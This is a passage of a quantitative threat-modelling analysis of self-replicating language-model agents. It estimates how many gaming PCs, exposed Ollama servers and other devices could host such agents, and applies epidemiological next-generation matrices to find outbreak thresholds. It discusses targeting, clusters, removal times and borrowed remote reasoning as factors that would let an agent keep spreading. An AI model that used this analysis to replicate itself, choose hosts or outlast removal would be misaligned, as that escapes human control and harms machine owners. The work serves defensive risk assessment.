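Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from memory. An ordinary desktop reads its main memory at roughly 50 to 100 GB per second. Gaming graphics cards have their own memory, which they read at roughly 300 to 1,800 GB per second, and an H100 reads at about 3,000.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The "A10B" in the name of the 122-billion-parameter model means that about 10 billion parameters are active at a time. All 122 billion still have to be in memory, but at 4 bits per parameter the processor reads only about 5 GB per token. The table below applies the formula to all three models at 4 bits, using round numbers for bandwidth. The speeds shown are theoretical maximums, and real speeds are lower.

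| Model | Main memory (60 GB/s) | 8 GB gaming card (300 GB/s) | 24 GB gaming card (900 GB/s) | Two H100s (6,000 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 13 tokens/s | 67 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 27 billion | 4 | too large | 67 | 440 |
| 122 billion, 10 billion active | 12, with well over 61 GB | too large | too large | 1,200 |

A computer without a graphics card can run any of these models slowly if it has enough main memory, so it isn't necessarily a pivot-only device. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens for each machine it attacked (an invented figure), the 27-billion-parameter model would take over three hours in main memory and about 12 minutes on the 24 GB card.

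Reading is the bigger problem for such a computer, since agents read far more than they write. Processing a token of input takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁵ operations to read 20,000 tokens of program output and web pages. That takes about 22 seconds on a gaming card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second, and 18 minutes on an ordinary processor that sustains one trillion. An agent might still make progress on the slower machine, but the machine would be a poor host. The estimates below therefore count only machines that can hold the whole model in fast memory attached to a graphics processor. A looser definition would add a great many PCs.

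### Gaming PCs

Gaming PCs are the easiest population to measure because Valve, which runs the Steam game store, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware. The July 2026 figures in the table combine numbers from TechRadar (2026), HotHardware, and Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). The November figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), which lists only the 8, 12, 16 and 24 GB memory sizes, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

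| Graphics memory | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 78% | at least 75% |
| More than 8 GB | 53% | at least 40% |
| 16 GB or more | 36% | at least 19% |
| More than 16 GB | 10% | at least 2% |

Steam's hardware survey showed the share of 16 GB cards falling by about half between July and November, a drop too large to reflect a real change in what gamers own. Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) says the November swings look like a sampling error or a change in how the survey detects memory, and GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* also suggests a change of method. The July figure isn't a safe baseline either. HotHardware attributed that month's surge in 16 GB cards to a quirk of the survey, since cheaper and older cards dominate the list of individual models. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB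 of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) attributes part of the surge to better reporting of AMD's Radeon cards.

The disagreement between the two months matters little for a small model. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on an 8 GB card with about 2.5 GB to spare, and the share of machines with at least that much memory was 75% or a little more in both months. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the share could be anywhere between 2% and 36%, depending on which month's figures are right and whether the agent can run the model in 16 GB. The low end seems more likely, because the usual 4-bit file alone fills a 16 GB card. Some of July's 10% may also be misleading. Club386 lists 64 GB among that month's fastest-growing sizes, and no mainstream gaming card has that much, so these are presumably computers whose graphics processor shares the main memory.

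### Servers that already run models

No survey comparable to Steam's covers internet-facing servers. Air and colleagues say the fraction with suitable graphics processors is still small but give no figure. The best available evidence comes from counts of language models that people run on their own machines and leave reachable from the internet. Most of these counts cover Ollama, a free program for running models locally.

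SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different hosts running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) used that total in its headline when it reported the result in January. But 36% of those hosts appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025. About half looked like honeypots because they ran implausibly many services at once, and removing these left 10,600.

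The two counts are closer than they look. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day. If the scanners saw each active host about once a day, that is also roughly the number of active hosts, and it is near the unfiltered daily figure. So probably 10,000 to 25,000 Ollama hosts were exposed at any one time, and the count of 175,000 mostly reflects turnover and changing addresses.

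Many of them would be poorly suited to hosting an agent. Censys found that 87% of the models running on these machines took up less than 10 GB, and 1% took up more than 50 GB. If those shares hold across 10,600 hosts, roughly 1,300 machines run a model nearly as large as a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and about 120 run one large enough to need datacenter hardware. These estimates are approximate because the percentages are of models, not hosts. A machine that runs a 3 GB model may also have plenty of memory to spare. But SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations it saw, and that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of hosts. SentinelLABS interprets this as a sign that owners choose models to fit the memory they have.

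Exposed Ollama hosts are only a subset of capable servers, since most owners of expensive graphics processors presumably don't leave an inference program open to strangers. If we assume ten capable internet-facing servers for every one in the Censys count, and 100 million internet-facing servers in all, the compute share for the 27-billion-parameter model would be about 0.01%. At a thousand to one, it would be about 1%.

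### Offices and all connected devices

Office computers rarely have gaming cards, but some are recent Apple computers, whose graphics processors can use the main memory, which is faster than in most PCs. One with 16 GB of memory, read at 120 GB per second, could run the 9-billion-parameter model at up to 27 tokens a second. Apple shipped 9% of the PCs sold in 2025 (25.6 million of 284.7 million), according to figures from the market researcher IDC that 3DTested (2026) reproduces. Steam's survey includes few of them because 94% of Steam users run Windows.

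Individual offices also differ widely from the average, so any single figure for "office networks" depends on a guess about the mix of offices. A law firm with 1,000 laptops might not have a single machine that can run the 27-billion-parameter model. An engineering firm of the same size might have 150 workstations with large graphics cards, and a university might have a few racks of datacenter processors.

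IDC forecast shipments of about 250 million PCs and 140 million tablets for 2026. Its *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast about 1.1 billion phones. PCs are about one in six of these shipments, but a larger share of the devices in use because people keep them longer. Cameras, routers, televisions and other connected devices outnumber all three kinds. If PCs are 5 to 10% of all connected devices, and 10 to 30% of PCs can run the small model at a useful speed, the compute share for all connected devices is 0.5 to 3%. Expensive phones also have enough memory for a small model, but this estimate leaves them out because they overheat, run on batteries and seldom accept incoming connections.

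The ranges in the next table are illustrative. The gaming PC ranges are based on survey data, except in the last column. All other ranges combine the counts above with assumptions.

| Population | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs | 75–78% | 2–36%, probably under 20% | under 1% |
| Office networks, on average | 5–30% | 1–5% | under 0.5% |
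| Internet-facing servers | 0.05–2% | 0.01–1% | 0.001–0.2% |
| All connected devices | 0.5–3% | 0.05–0.5% | under 0.05% |

Even a tiny share of servers can be a large number of machines. One in ten thousand would be 10,000 servers, nearly as many as the Witty worm infected.

These figures also include hardware that may be switched off or in use. A graphics card that is running a game or training a model has little memory left for anything else. SentinelLABS found that Ollama hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models on average than other hosts, but were less often running one when scanned. Only about 5,000 hosts combined useful capabilities with high uptime, averaging 87%.

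### The share among vulnerable machines

The compute share $g$ is a fraction of vulnerable machines, while surveys and shipment figures describe all machines. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of all machines can run the model, and that a capable machine is $a$ times as likely to be vulnerable as an incapable one. Then

$$g = \frac{a\,h}{a\,h + (1-h)}$$

If $h$ is 2%, $g$ is 5.8% when capable machines are three times as likely as other machines to be vulnerable, and 0.7% when they are a third as likely. No survey measures this ratio, $a$, and there are reasonable arguments both for it being above 1 and for it being below 1.

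PCs that can run a capable model are probably less vulnerable to compromise than other PCs. A computer with 24 GB of graphics memory is usually fairly new, runs a current operating system and has an owner who takes an interest in it. The machines that go unpatched for years tend to be old. Conficker, for example, survived for a long time on outdated versions of Windows. Large datacenter clusters are probably less vulnerable too, because they have professional administrators and few of their machines are directly reachable from the internet.

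For small servers that people set up to experiment with AI, by contrast, $a$ could easily be above 1. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so the owner or a hosting company's template must have opened up every exposed host in the Censys count. People who leave a server exposed may well skip other precautions. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16 to 19% of the hosts it studied, which makes their owners harder to find and warn.

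Air and colleagues expect that finding reachable, exploitable GPU servers will be the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory. That seems right for the models they tested, but finding servers would be less of a bottleneck if a much smaller model were good enough.

### Smaller models fit more machines

Whoever builds a weight-carrying agent has to choose a model, and the choice involves a trade-off. A smaller model can run on more machines but will generally fail more often at breaking into them and setting up a copy. Let $\sigma$ be the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine produces a working copy. If the agent picks vulnerable machines at random, each attempt produces on average

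$$g \times \sigma$$

working copies, so a small model does better than a large one if its advantage in $g$ outweighs its disadvantage in $\sigma$.

On gaming PCs, smaller models have a large advantage in $g$. As an illustration, the November figures and the 33% success rate of the 27-billion-parameter model in Air and colleagues' tests imply that a model needing a 24 GB card would produce about 0.8 copies per hundred attempts (0.023 × 0.33). A model that fits on an 8 GB card would match that with a success rate of 1%. If the larger model could fit on a 16 GB card, the smaller one would need a success rate of 8 or 9%.

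The gap is narrower among servers. In the Censys data, between 24 and 64% of running models took up as much memory as a 9-billion-parameter model, while 13% took up more than 10 GB. If capable servers follow the same pattern, the small model could run on two to five times as many of them as the larger one, so it would need a fifth to a half of the larger model's success rate to spread to as many servers.

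Nobody knows whether a 9-billion-parameter model could achieve even a 1% success rate, since Air and colleagues tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter model they tested produced no working copies in 25 attempts, and if a model's success rate is zero, more suitable machines will not help it spread. They also deliberately chose easy targets. Against better defended machines, a weak model's success rate might well fall faster than a strong model's.

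Size is also not a reliable guide to ability. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded more often than the 122-billion-parameter one, but each had fewer than 50 counted runs, so the gap could be chance. The smaller model was from a newer generation and uses all of its parameters for every token, while the larger one uses about 10 billion. An attacker who chose the smaller model would therefore have many more possible hosts, with no lower success rate on these tests.

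Air and colleagues say that their two smaller models could self-replicate on consumer hardware, because both are under the 40 billion parameters that a top gaming card can handle. The weights should fit in memory, since 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 20 GB. But the experiments ran on datacenter processors with 80 GB, which leave far more room for text and don't require such heavy quantization. No one has yet measured how often a copy on a gaming card would succeed.

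### Which way the share is moving

The memory needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

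In a talk published by AI Engineer, the practitioner Ahmad Osman said that the smallest setup that could run a usable coding agent in the summer of 2025 was four RTX 3090 cards or one professional card, and that a year later one RTX 3090 was enough. Each RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, so the requirement fell from 96 GB to 24 GB. Based on the Steam survey, that raises the share of gaming PCs that could run such an agent from practically none to at least 2%. Another halving, to 12 GB, would raise it to about 40%. The share rises in jumps because most gaming cards have 8, 12 or 16 GB, so it changes very little until a model becomes small enough to fit one of those sizes.

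Weight-carrying agents depend more on hacking skill than on general ability, and open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag behind the best closed models at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, compared with an average of four months in general ability in May. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. That gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

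Those estimates are for the best open models of any size, which are far too big to run on a gaming card. Among these, Epoch ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, highest in cybersecurity. Later in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet released to users to create working exploits, for about $1,000 each. If a lack of powerful exploits is the main limit on large worms, as Halstead and Righetti argue, this is a sign that the limit is weakening, but so far only for agents with access to datacenter hardware.

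Models small enough for a gaming card must lag the best closed models by at least as much as the best open models do, and probably by much more. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary, Osman forecasts that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one 32 GB card by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is one of the models AISI found to be 4 to 7 months behind, so its hacking ability is roughly that of the best closed models from around the start of 2026. If the forecast is right, that ability will take nearly two years to reach a gaming card, about twice as long as the upper end of Epoch's estimate for general benchmarks. Osman calls the forecast conservative, so the delay may be shorter.

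The memory in people's computers changes more slowly. The share of Steam users with 16 GB cards rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 17% in November 2026, using the lower of the two recent figures, and better counting may explain part of that rise. A shortage of memory chips, which IDC blames on demand from AI datacenters, is also holding back new purchases. In November 2025, IDC expected PC shipments to fall by 2.4% in 2026. *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (Ubrani and Reith, 2026) later put the fall at 11.3%. IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) kept that forecast in June but warned of a 20% drop in the fourth quarter, with no meaningful relief before the end of 2027.

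Forecasts for phones have worsened as well. In February, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall by 12.9% in 2026 and recover slightly in 2027. The fall would take annual shipments to their lowest level in more than a decade. Popal and Jeronimo describe the forecast as a sharp cut from the one IDC made in November 2025.

Lower PC sales slow the growth in the share of PCs that can run a capable model, but don't reverse it. Suppose 1.5 billion PCs are in use, 10% of old PCs and 20% of new ones can run a certain model, and each new PC replaces an old one. At the 2025 level of 285 million sales, the share would rise by 1.9 percentage points in a year. At 250 million, it would rise by 1.7 points. A shortage would have a larger effect if manufacturers also put less memory into each machine. If only 15% of new PCs could run the model, 250 million sales would raise the share by about 0.8 points.

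Most of the memory that PC and phone makers can't get is going into datacenters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that hardware sits in large, professionally managed clusters, so it adds more to the world's computing power than to the number of vulnerable hosts. But a single security flaw in one of these clusters might give an agent access to thousands of capable machines at once.

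## The outbreak threshold when only some hosts can reason

Whether a given compute share can sustain an outbreak depends on how many machines each working agent breaks into. In the strictest case, which is also the easiest to calculate, each agent reasons only on its own machine, so an infected pivot-only device cannot infect others. Air and colleagues' copies worked this way, since each ran its own weights and needed no outside help after the transfer. But every machine in their longest chain had a data-center processor, so they in effect tested a compute share of 100%. Guan and colleagues' worm does not fit this case, because its agents on weak machines use stronger ones to reason.

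Existing epidemic models of AI agents leave out the hardware limit. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread of their self-copying prompts through a network of identical agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* allows for different types of agent, using a standard tool called the next-generation matrix, but its types are families of models. The same tool works for types of hardware. The running example uses an unrestricted reproduction number of $R_0 = 5$ and a compute share of $g = 0.02$, which are illustrative values rather than estimates.

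### Building the next-generation matrix

If all machines are alike, the reproduction number is a simple average. With two types, it's less obvious what to average over, because the mix of infected machines can change from one generation to the next. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, give the example of an infection that alternates between mosquitoes and animals. Suppose one mosquito infects eight animals on average and one animal infects half a mosquito. Infections grow eightfold in one generation and halve in the next, so they quadruple every two generations. The sensible value for the reproduction number is therefore 2, although neither a mosquito nor an animal infects two others on average. In general, they define the reproduction number as the factor by which infections grow each generation once the mix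 has settled down.

We calculate that factor from a matrix that records who infects whom. In Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, each column represents the type that infects and each row represents the type that becomes infected. Two types therefore give four entries.

An agent on a compute host infects $R_0$ machines before defenders remove it, as long as nearly all machines are still susceptible. If it picks vulnerable machines blindly, a fraction $g$ of its victims are compute hosts. That makes $R_0 g = 0.1$ compute hosts and $R_0(1-g) = 4.9$ pivot-only devices, and these two numbers fill the first column. The second column is for infected pivot-only devices. They infect nobody, so both of its entries are zero:

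$$K = \begin{pmatrix} R_0\, g & 0 \\ R_0 (1-g) & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 4.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $K$ by the numbers of compute hosts and pivot-only devices infected in one generation gives the numbers for the next. An eigenvalue of $K$ is a factor by which some particular mix grows while its proportions stay the same, and the largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number. For any two-by-two matrix it equals

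$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{trace} + \sqrt{\text{trace}^2 - 4\det}\,\right)$$

The trace is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, here $R_0 g + 0$. The determinant, $\det$, is the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two. Each product contains a zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula reduces to the trace:

$$R_c = R_0\, g, \qquad \text{and the outbreak can grow only if } g > \frac{1}{R_0}$$

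In the example, $R_c$ is $5 \times 0.02 = 0.1$, so each generation is a tenth the size of the one before, and the outbreak dies out. For the outbreak to grow, the compute share would have to be above 20%, or each agent would have to infect more than 50 machines at a compute share of 2%.

The result mirrors one about vaccines. van den Driessche (2017) explains in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* that a disease can't spread if a perfect vaccine protects more than $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population, which is 80% when $R_0$ is 5. Like a vaccinated person, a machine that can't run the model doesn't pass the infection on, but it still gets infected.

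More infectious agents need a smaller compute share to cause an outbreak. Van den Driessche lists an $R_0$ of 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s, and an agent that infectious would need a share of only 7%. Zou and colleagues fitted a starting $R_0$ of 16 to Code Red, which gives a threshold of about 6%. If $R_0$ is 5, the threshold is 20%, which is higher than almost all the plausible compute shares for a 27-billion-parameter model. Only the most generous reading of the data on gaming PCs exceeds it. Among gaming PCs, the share for a 9-billion-parameter model would easily exceed 20%, if a model that small could break in and copy itself often enough to give an $R_0$ of 5.

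### Many infections, little spread

The next table compares two outbreaks, each starting from 100 infected compute hosts with $R_0$ at 5. They differ only in compute share, which is 2% in one and 30% in the other. Each row shows the number of machines newly infected in one generation.

| Generation | Compute hosts (2% share) | Pivot-only devices (2% share) | Compute hosts (30% share) | Pivot-only devices (30% share) |
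|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 490 | 150 | 350 |
| 2 | 1 | 49 | 225 | 525 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 338 | 788 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 506 | 1,181 |

Both outbreaks infect exactly 500 machines in generation 1, which is fivefold growth. They diverge only in the next generation, when one adds 50 machines and the other 750. In the smaller outbreak, the initial agents infect five machines each, but those machines go on to infect an average of 0.1. Someone counting infections in generation 1 might therefore reasonably conclude that both outbreaks were out of control. Any outbreak of this kind must start on compute hosts, so an early estimate of its reproduction number can be badly wrong.

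An outbreak below the threshold can still do a lot of damage. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* includes a formula for the expected total size of such an outbreak, summed over all generations. With the matrix above, each initial compute host leads on average to about 6.6 infected machines, counting itself, of which 5.4 are pivot-only. An attacker who starts with 100 compute hosts would end up with about 656 infected machines, 83% of which would never run an agent.

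An outbreak can also grow when most infected machines infect nobody. With $R_0$ at 100 and the same 2% compute share, $R_c$ is 2, so infections double every generation even though 98% of infected machines don't pass the infection on. Transmission was also very uneven in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, which had no hardware limit. Agents infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model, but in one run, one item an agent wrote infected 14 others directly and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, counting onward spread.

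### Dead-end hosts

Epidemiologists who study diseases carried by animals have long dealt with hosts that catch an infection and don't pass it on. West Nile virus circulates between mosquitoes and birds. Infected mosquitoes also bite people and horses, which may become seriously ill, but according to *West Nile Virus* they rarely have enough virus in their blood to infect another mosquito. Fairly direct evidence for horses comes from *Experimental Infection of Horses with West Nile virus* (Bunning, Bowen and colleagues, 2002), in which infected mosquitoes bit 12 horses and uninfected mosquitoes then fed on eight of them. The highest level of virus in those eight was only about 460 infectious units per milliliter of blood.

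*Quantifying the invasion risk of West Nile virus* (Ferraguti, Dimas Martins and Artzy-Randrup, 2023) builds a next-generation matrix for three kinds of mosquito, birds and people. In the model, people catch the virus but never transmit it, like the pivot-only devices in the strict case, so mosquito bites on people don't help the virus spread.

One of their results suggests that counting infected devices can mislead anyone tracking an agent. In the model, the mosquito type *pipiens* contributed most to the spread of the virus in natural habitats but caused only 22% of the human infections there, while another type, *molestus*, caused 41%. So the source of the most dead-end infections may not be what keeps an outbreak going. Transmission can also depend on very few kinds of host. *Fine-Scale Variation in Vector Host Use and Force of Infection*, a field study in suburban Chicago, found that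 two bird species, the American robin and the house sparrow, produced 95.8% of the infectious mosquitoes. A defender facing agents of the strict kind could clean thousands of infected cameras without changing $R_c$.

Dead-end hosts are still worth monitoring. *West Nile virus unmasked* points out that sick horses are often the first sign that the virus is active in an area. Health authorities can use the extra time to control mosquitoes. A cluster of infected routers or cameras could similarly indicate that a working agent is somewhere within reach of them.

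The label "dead-end" can rest on thin evidence, however. *Australian vertebrate hosts of Japanese encephalitis virus* notes that researchers have often treated horses as dead-end hosts for that virus too, but the data are limited and conflicting, and the only experimental infection study it found used three horses. For language model agents, a mistake here could matter more than any other. Suppose that each infected pivot-only device infects $b$ machines after all, instead of none, and picks them blindly as well. The second column of the matrix is no longer zero, but the determinant still is, so the reproduction number is again the trace:

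$$R_c = R_0\, g + b\,(1-g)$$

In the example, the outbreak grows if $b$ exceeds 0.92. That is less than a fifth of the figure for a compute host, but it is enough because there are 49 pivot-only devices for every compute host.

Slow inference in main memory probably wouldn't get an agent that far. With a 27-billion-parameter model, I roughly estimate that an ordinary computer would take about 15 times as long to generate text as one with a good gaming card, and about 50 times as long to process input. If infections fall in proportion, $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.33, and $R_c$ is between 0.2 and 0.43. Even these figures assume that every pivot-only device has enough main memory to hold the model, and cameras and routers have far too little. Borrowed reasoning could raise $b$ much more.

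### Wasted attacks

Some Australian mosquitoes that carry Japanese encephalitis take a large share of their blood meals from kangaroos and wallabies. The Australian review suggests that these animals may act as "dilution hosts", which slow a disease by absorbing bites that would otherwise infect better hosts. Pivot-only devices might similarly protect compute hosts by absorbing attacks, but only if the agent's spread is limited by how many attacks it can make.

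Suppose a network has 1,000 vulnerable machines, of which 20 are compute hosts, and somebody connects 1,000 vulnerable cameras to it. The compute share falls from 2% to 1%. If the agent spends most of its time working out how to break into each machine, it still infects five machines in all, so $R_0$ stays at 5 and $R_c$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. But if it spends most of its time searching for vulnerable machines, as a randomly scanning worm does, the cameras double the number it finds, so $R_0$ rises to 10 and $R_c$ stays at 0.1.

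*Ecological specialization in vectors alters transmission thresholds and endemic dynamics* (Althouse, 2026) draws much the same distinction for mosquitoes, between models in which the insect's capacity to bite limits transmission and models in which its chance of meeting a host does. An agent that reasons its way into each machine is probably closer to the first kind, so a large population of weak devices would slow it down by using up its attacks. Patching only the weak devices could therefore backfire by leaving the agent with more attacks to direct at compute hosts.

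### Better defenses and better targeting

The formula $R_c = R_0 g$ treats compute hosts and pivot-only devices as equally easy to break into and equally likely to be attacked. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The compute share already excludes machines with no usable flaw, but attacks on vulnerable compute hosts and on pivot-only devices may still succeed at different rates. Let $d$ be the first rate divided by the second, with $R_0$ calculated at the pivot-only rate.

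Unequal contact needs a second factor, $c$. Ferraguti and colleagues measured mosquitoes' preferences with a selection ratio, which is the share of bites that a species receives divided by its share of the available hosts. A ratio of 1 means that the mosquitoes bite at random. For agents, $c$ is the share of attacks aimed at compute hosts divided by $g$. The top-left entry of the matrix becomes $R_0\,c\,d\,g$ and the second column stays at zero, so

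$$R_c = R_0\, c\, d\, g, \qquad \text{and growth requires } g > \frac{1}{R_0\, c\, d}$$

The table applies this to the running example.

| Compute hosts compared with other vulnerable machines | $c$ | $d$ | Compute share needed | $R_c$ at a 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Half as easy to break into | 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.05 |
| A tenth as easy to break into | 1 | 0.1 | no share is enough | 0.01 |
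| Three times their share of attacks | 3 | 1 | 6.7% | 0.30 |
| Ten times their share of attacks | 10 | 1 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Ten times their share, half as easy | 10 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.50 |
| Thirty times their share, half as easy | 30 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.50 |

Good defenses on compute hosts can stop an untargeted agent from sustaining itself. If $d$ is below one fifth, an agent with an $R_0$ of 5 can't keep spreading even in a population consisting only of compute hosts. Less defense is enough when compute hosts are a smaller share of the population. With a compute share of 30%, $R_c$ is 1.5, and securing just over a third of the compute hosts, or about a tenth of all vulnerable machines, brings it below 1. Van den Driessche describes the general version of this calculation, the type reproduction number, which shows how much control a disease requires if the effort goes into one kind of host.

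Targeting helps the agent and has more room to change the result. At a 2% compute share, $c$ can be as high as 50, which means every attack is on a compute host. The compute share then drops out of the formula, leaving $R_c = R_0\,d$, and rarity would slow the agent only by making suitable targets take longer to find. In mosquito models, even smaller changes in targeting can have large effects. Althouse compared mosquitoes that seek out preferred hosts with mosquitoes that bite whatever they meet, with all other values equal. Seeking out preferred hosts doubled the reproduction number and in some cases raised it from below 1 to above 1. In Ferraguti and colleagues' model, feeding preference was one of the two factors that most influenced the reproduction number.

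Blind targeting is the least plausible assumption, since a language model agent examines a machine before attacking it. But the agent may learn little about the hardware from outside, and checking many machines takes time it could have spent on attacks. The lost time would reduce $R_0$, so $c$ and $R_0$ aren't really independent.

A server that many machines can reach is more likely to be attacked, and once infected it may also be able to reach more targets. If compute hosts received twice their share of attacks and could each infect twice as many machines, $R_c$ would quadruple to 0.4. For contact rates that vary in this way across a whole population, Van den Driessche gives the reproduction number as the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean, so a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5 gives 10.

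### Compute hosts near other compute hosts

Random mixing is doubtful for a related reason: machines with powerful graphics processors often sit together, in a research laboratory or a data center. An agent on one of them may reach many others without trying to identify them. If a fraction $\rho$ of its infections are among neighboring compute hosts and it makes the rest blindly, then

$$R_c = R_0\,[\rho + (1-\rho)\,g]$$

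In the running example, $R_c$ passes 1 when $\rho$ is a little over 18%. So an agent that finds just under one in five of its victims among similar neighbors could spread at a compute share of 2%, as long as it doesn't run out of neighbors.

In a small cluster, the agent would soon run out of new compute hosts to infect, and growth would then depend on reaching other clusters. Diekmann and colleagues derived the condition for this growth in their 1990 paper by treating each chain of infections within a group as one individual. If an infected compute host infects 0.8 others in its own cluster, a single break-in leads to an average of five infected compute hosts there, including the first. The outbreak then grows if each of the five infects more than 0.2 compute hosts in other clusters. Blind attacks wouldn't achieve that in the example, because each host's remaining 4.2 infections would include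 only 0.084 compute hosts. How often real networks provide routes between clusters depends on their layout.

### Removal of compute hosts

In the strict case, only compute hosts infect others, so only their removal affects the threshold. A camera that stays infected for years only adds to the count of infected machines.

An agent that infects one machine a day has an $R_0$ of 5 if each host stays infected for five days on average. At a compute share of 2%, it takes an average of 50 days to infect one compute host, so it has to survive longer than that to spread. The owner of an expensive graphics card might well notice within 50 days that something else is using it, although an owner who has forgotten about an old server might not. If owners removed infections after two days, the agent would need a compute share above 50%.

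The removal rate doesn't have to be the same for every compute host, since the threshold depends only on the average time a host stays infected. But a change in that average during the outbreak could move the agent across the threshold. At one infection a day and a 2% compute share, $R_c$ is 1.2 while infections last 60 days and falls to 0.4 once publicity shortens them to 20 days. Infections could also last longer, raising $R_c$, if a large outbreak overwhelmed the people removing the agent. Van den Driessche warns that in some more complicated disease models, an infection that starts on a large enough scale can persist even with a reproduction number below 1.

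An agent can spread even with a very small compute share if removal is slow enough. At one infection a week and with removal as slow as Conficker's, $R_0$ would be 110, and the agent would need a compute share of only 0.9% to spread. With a 2% share, it would spread without any targeting.

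## Devices that cannot run the model but can extend its reach

A pivot-only device can use the model remotely by sending text to an infected compute host and carrying out the commands it returns. This takes very little bandwidth, since a request containing 27,000 tokens of an agent's history is about 100 kilobytes of text, while the weights of a capable model take up tens of gigabytes. Because these devices can then spread the agent further, the strict threshold of $g > 1/R_0$ no longer applies.

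Guan and colleagues built their worm on this principle. Further spread then depends on how many agents each compute host can serve before they slow one another down. The simulator that Air and colleagues published with their experiment leaves this limit out. Users can change the number of targets, the network speed, the time horizon and the success rate, but not the share of targets with suitable processors or the number of agents each can serve. Agents can also buy or steal reasoning from outside services, but the calculations below assume that all of it comes from infected compute hosts.

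### The limit on borrowed reasoning

A compute host's reasoning capacity, $m$, is the number of infected machines, including the host itself, whose agents it can serve at full speed. In the strict case, each host serves only itself, so $m$ is 1.

Suppose an outbreak has reached 1,000 machines, the agents pick their targets blindly, and the compute share is 2%. About 20 of the machines are then compute hosts. If each can serve 10 agents, 200 agents can run at full speed, a fifth of the total. The outbreak therefore produces new infections at a fifth of the rate it would reach if every agent could run at full speed.

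In general, if a fraction $i$ of vulnerable machines carry the agent, a fraction $gi$ are infected compute hosts, and together they can serve $mgi$. They can't usefully serve more than $i$, because there are no more agents than that. Early in the outbreak, when nearly all machines are still susceptible,

$$\frac{di}{dt} \approx \left[\beta \min(1, mg) - \mu\right] i$$

where $\min$ picks the smaller of the two numbers. Dividing the infection rate by the removal rate gives

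$$R_c = R_0 \times \min(1, mg)$$

Capacity limits growth when $g$ is below $1/m$. In that range, the outbreak can grow only if $g > 1/(mR_0)$, which is the strict threshold divided by $m$. Once $g$ reaches $1/m$, every agent has all the reasoning it can use, so extra capacity makes no difference.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with $R_0 = 5$ and $g = 0.02$. The doubling times assume that an agent at full speed infects one machine a day, that infections last five days on average, and that copying takes no time.

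| Reasoning capacity ($m$) | Share of agents at full speed | $R_c$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1 | shrinks |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | shrinks |
| 10 | 20% | 1 | no growth |
| 15 | 30% | 1.5 | 6.9 days |
| 20 | 40% | 2 | 3.5 days |
| 50 | 100% | 5 | 0.9 days |
| 100 | 100% | 5 | 0.9 days |

The next-generation matrix gives the same formula if we attribute each infection to the compute host that supplied the reasoning. A fully used host accounts for $R_0 m$ infections over its lifetime, and a fraction $g$ of those are new compute hosts, so each host produces $R_0 m g$ new hosts. This also agrees with the earlier finding that the example outbreak grows once each pivot-only device infects more than 0.92 others. At $m = 10$, a host can support nine pivot-only devices, but there are 49 of them for every host, so the average pivot-only device infects $5 \times 9/49$, or 0.92, others.

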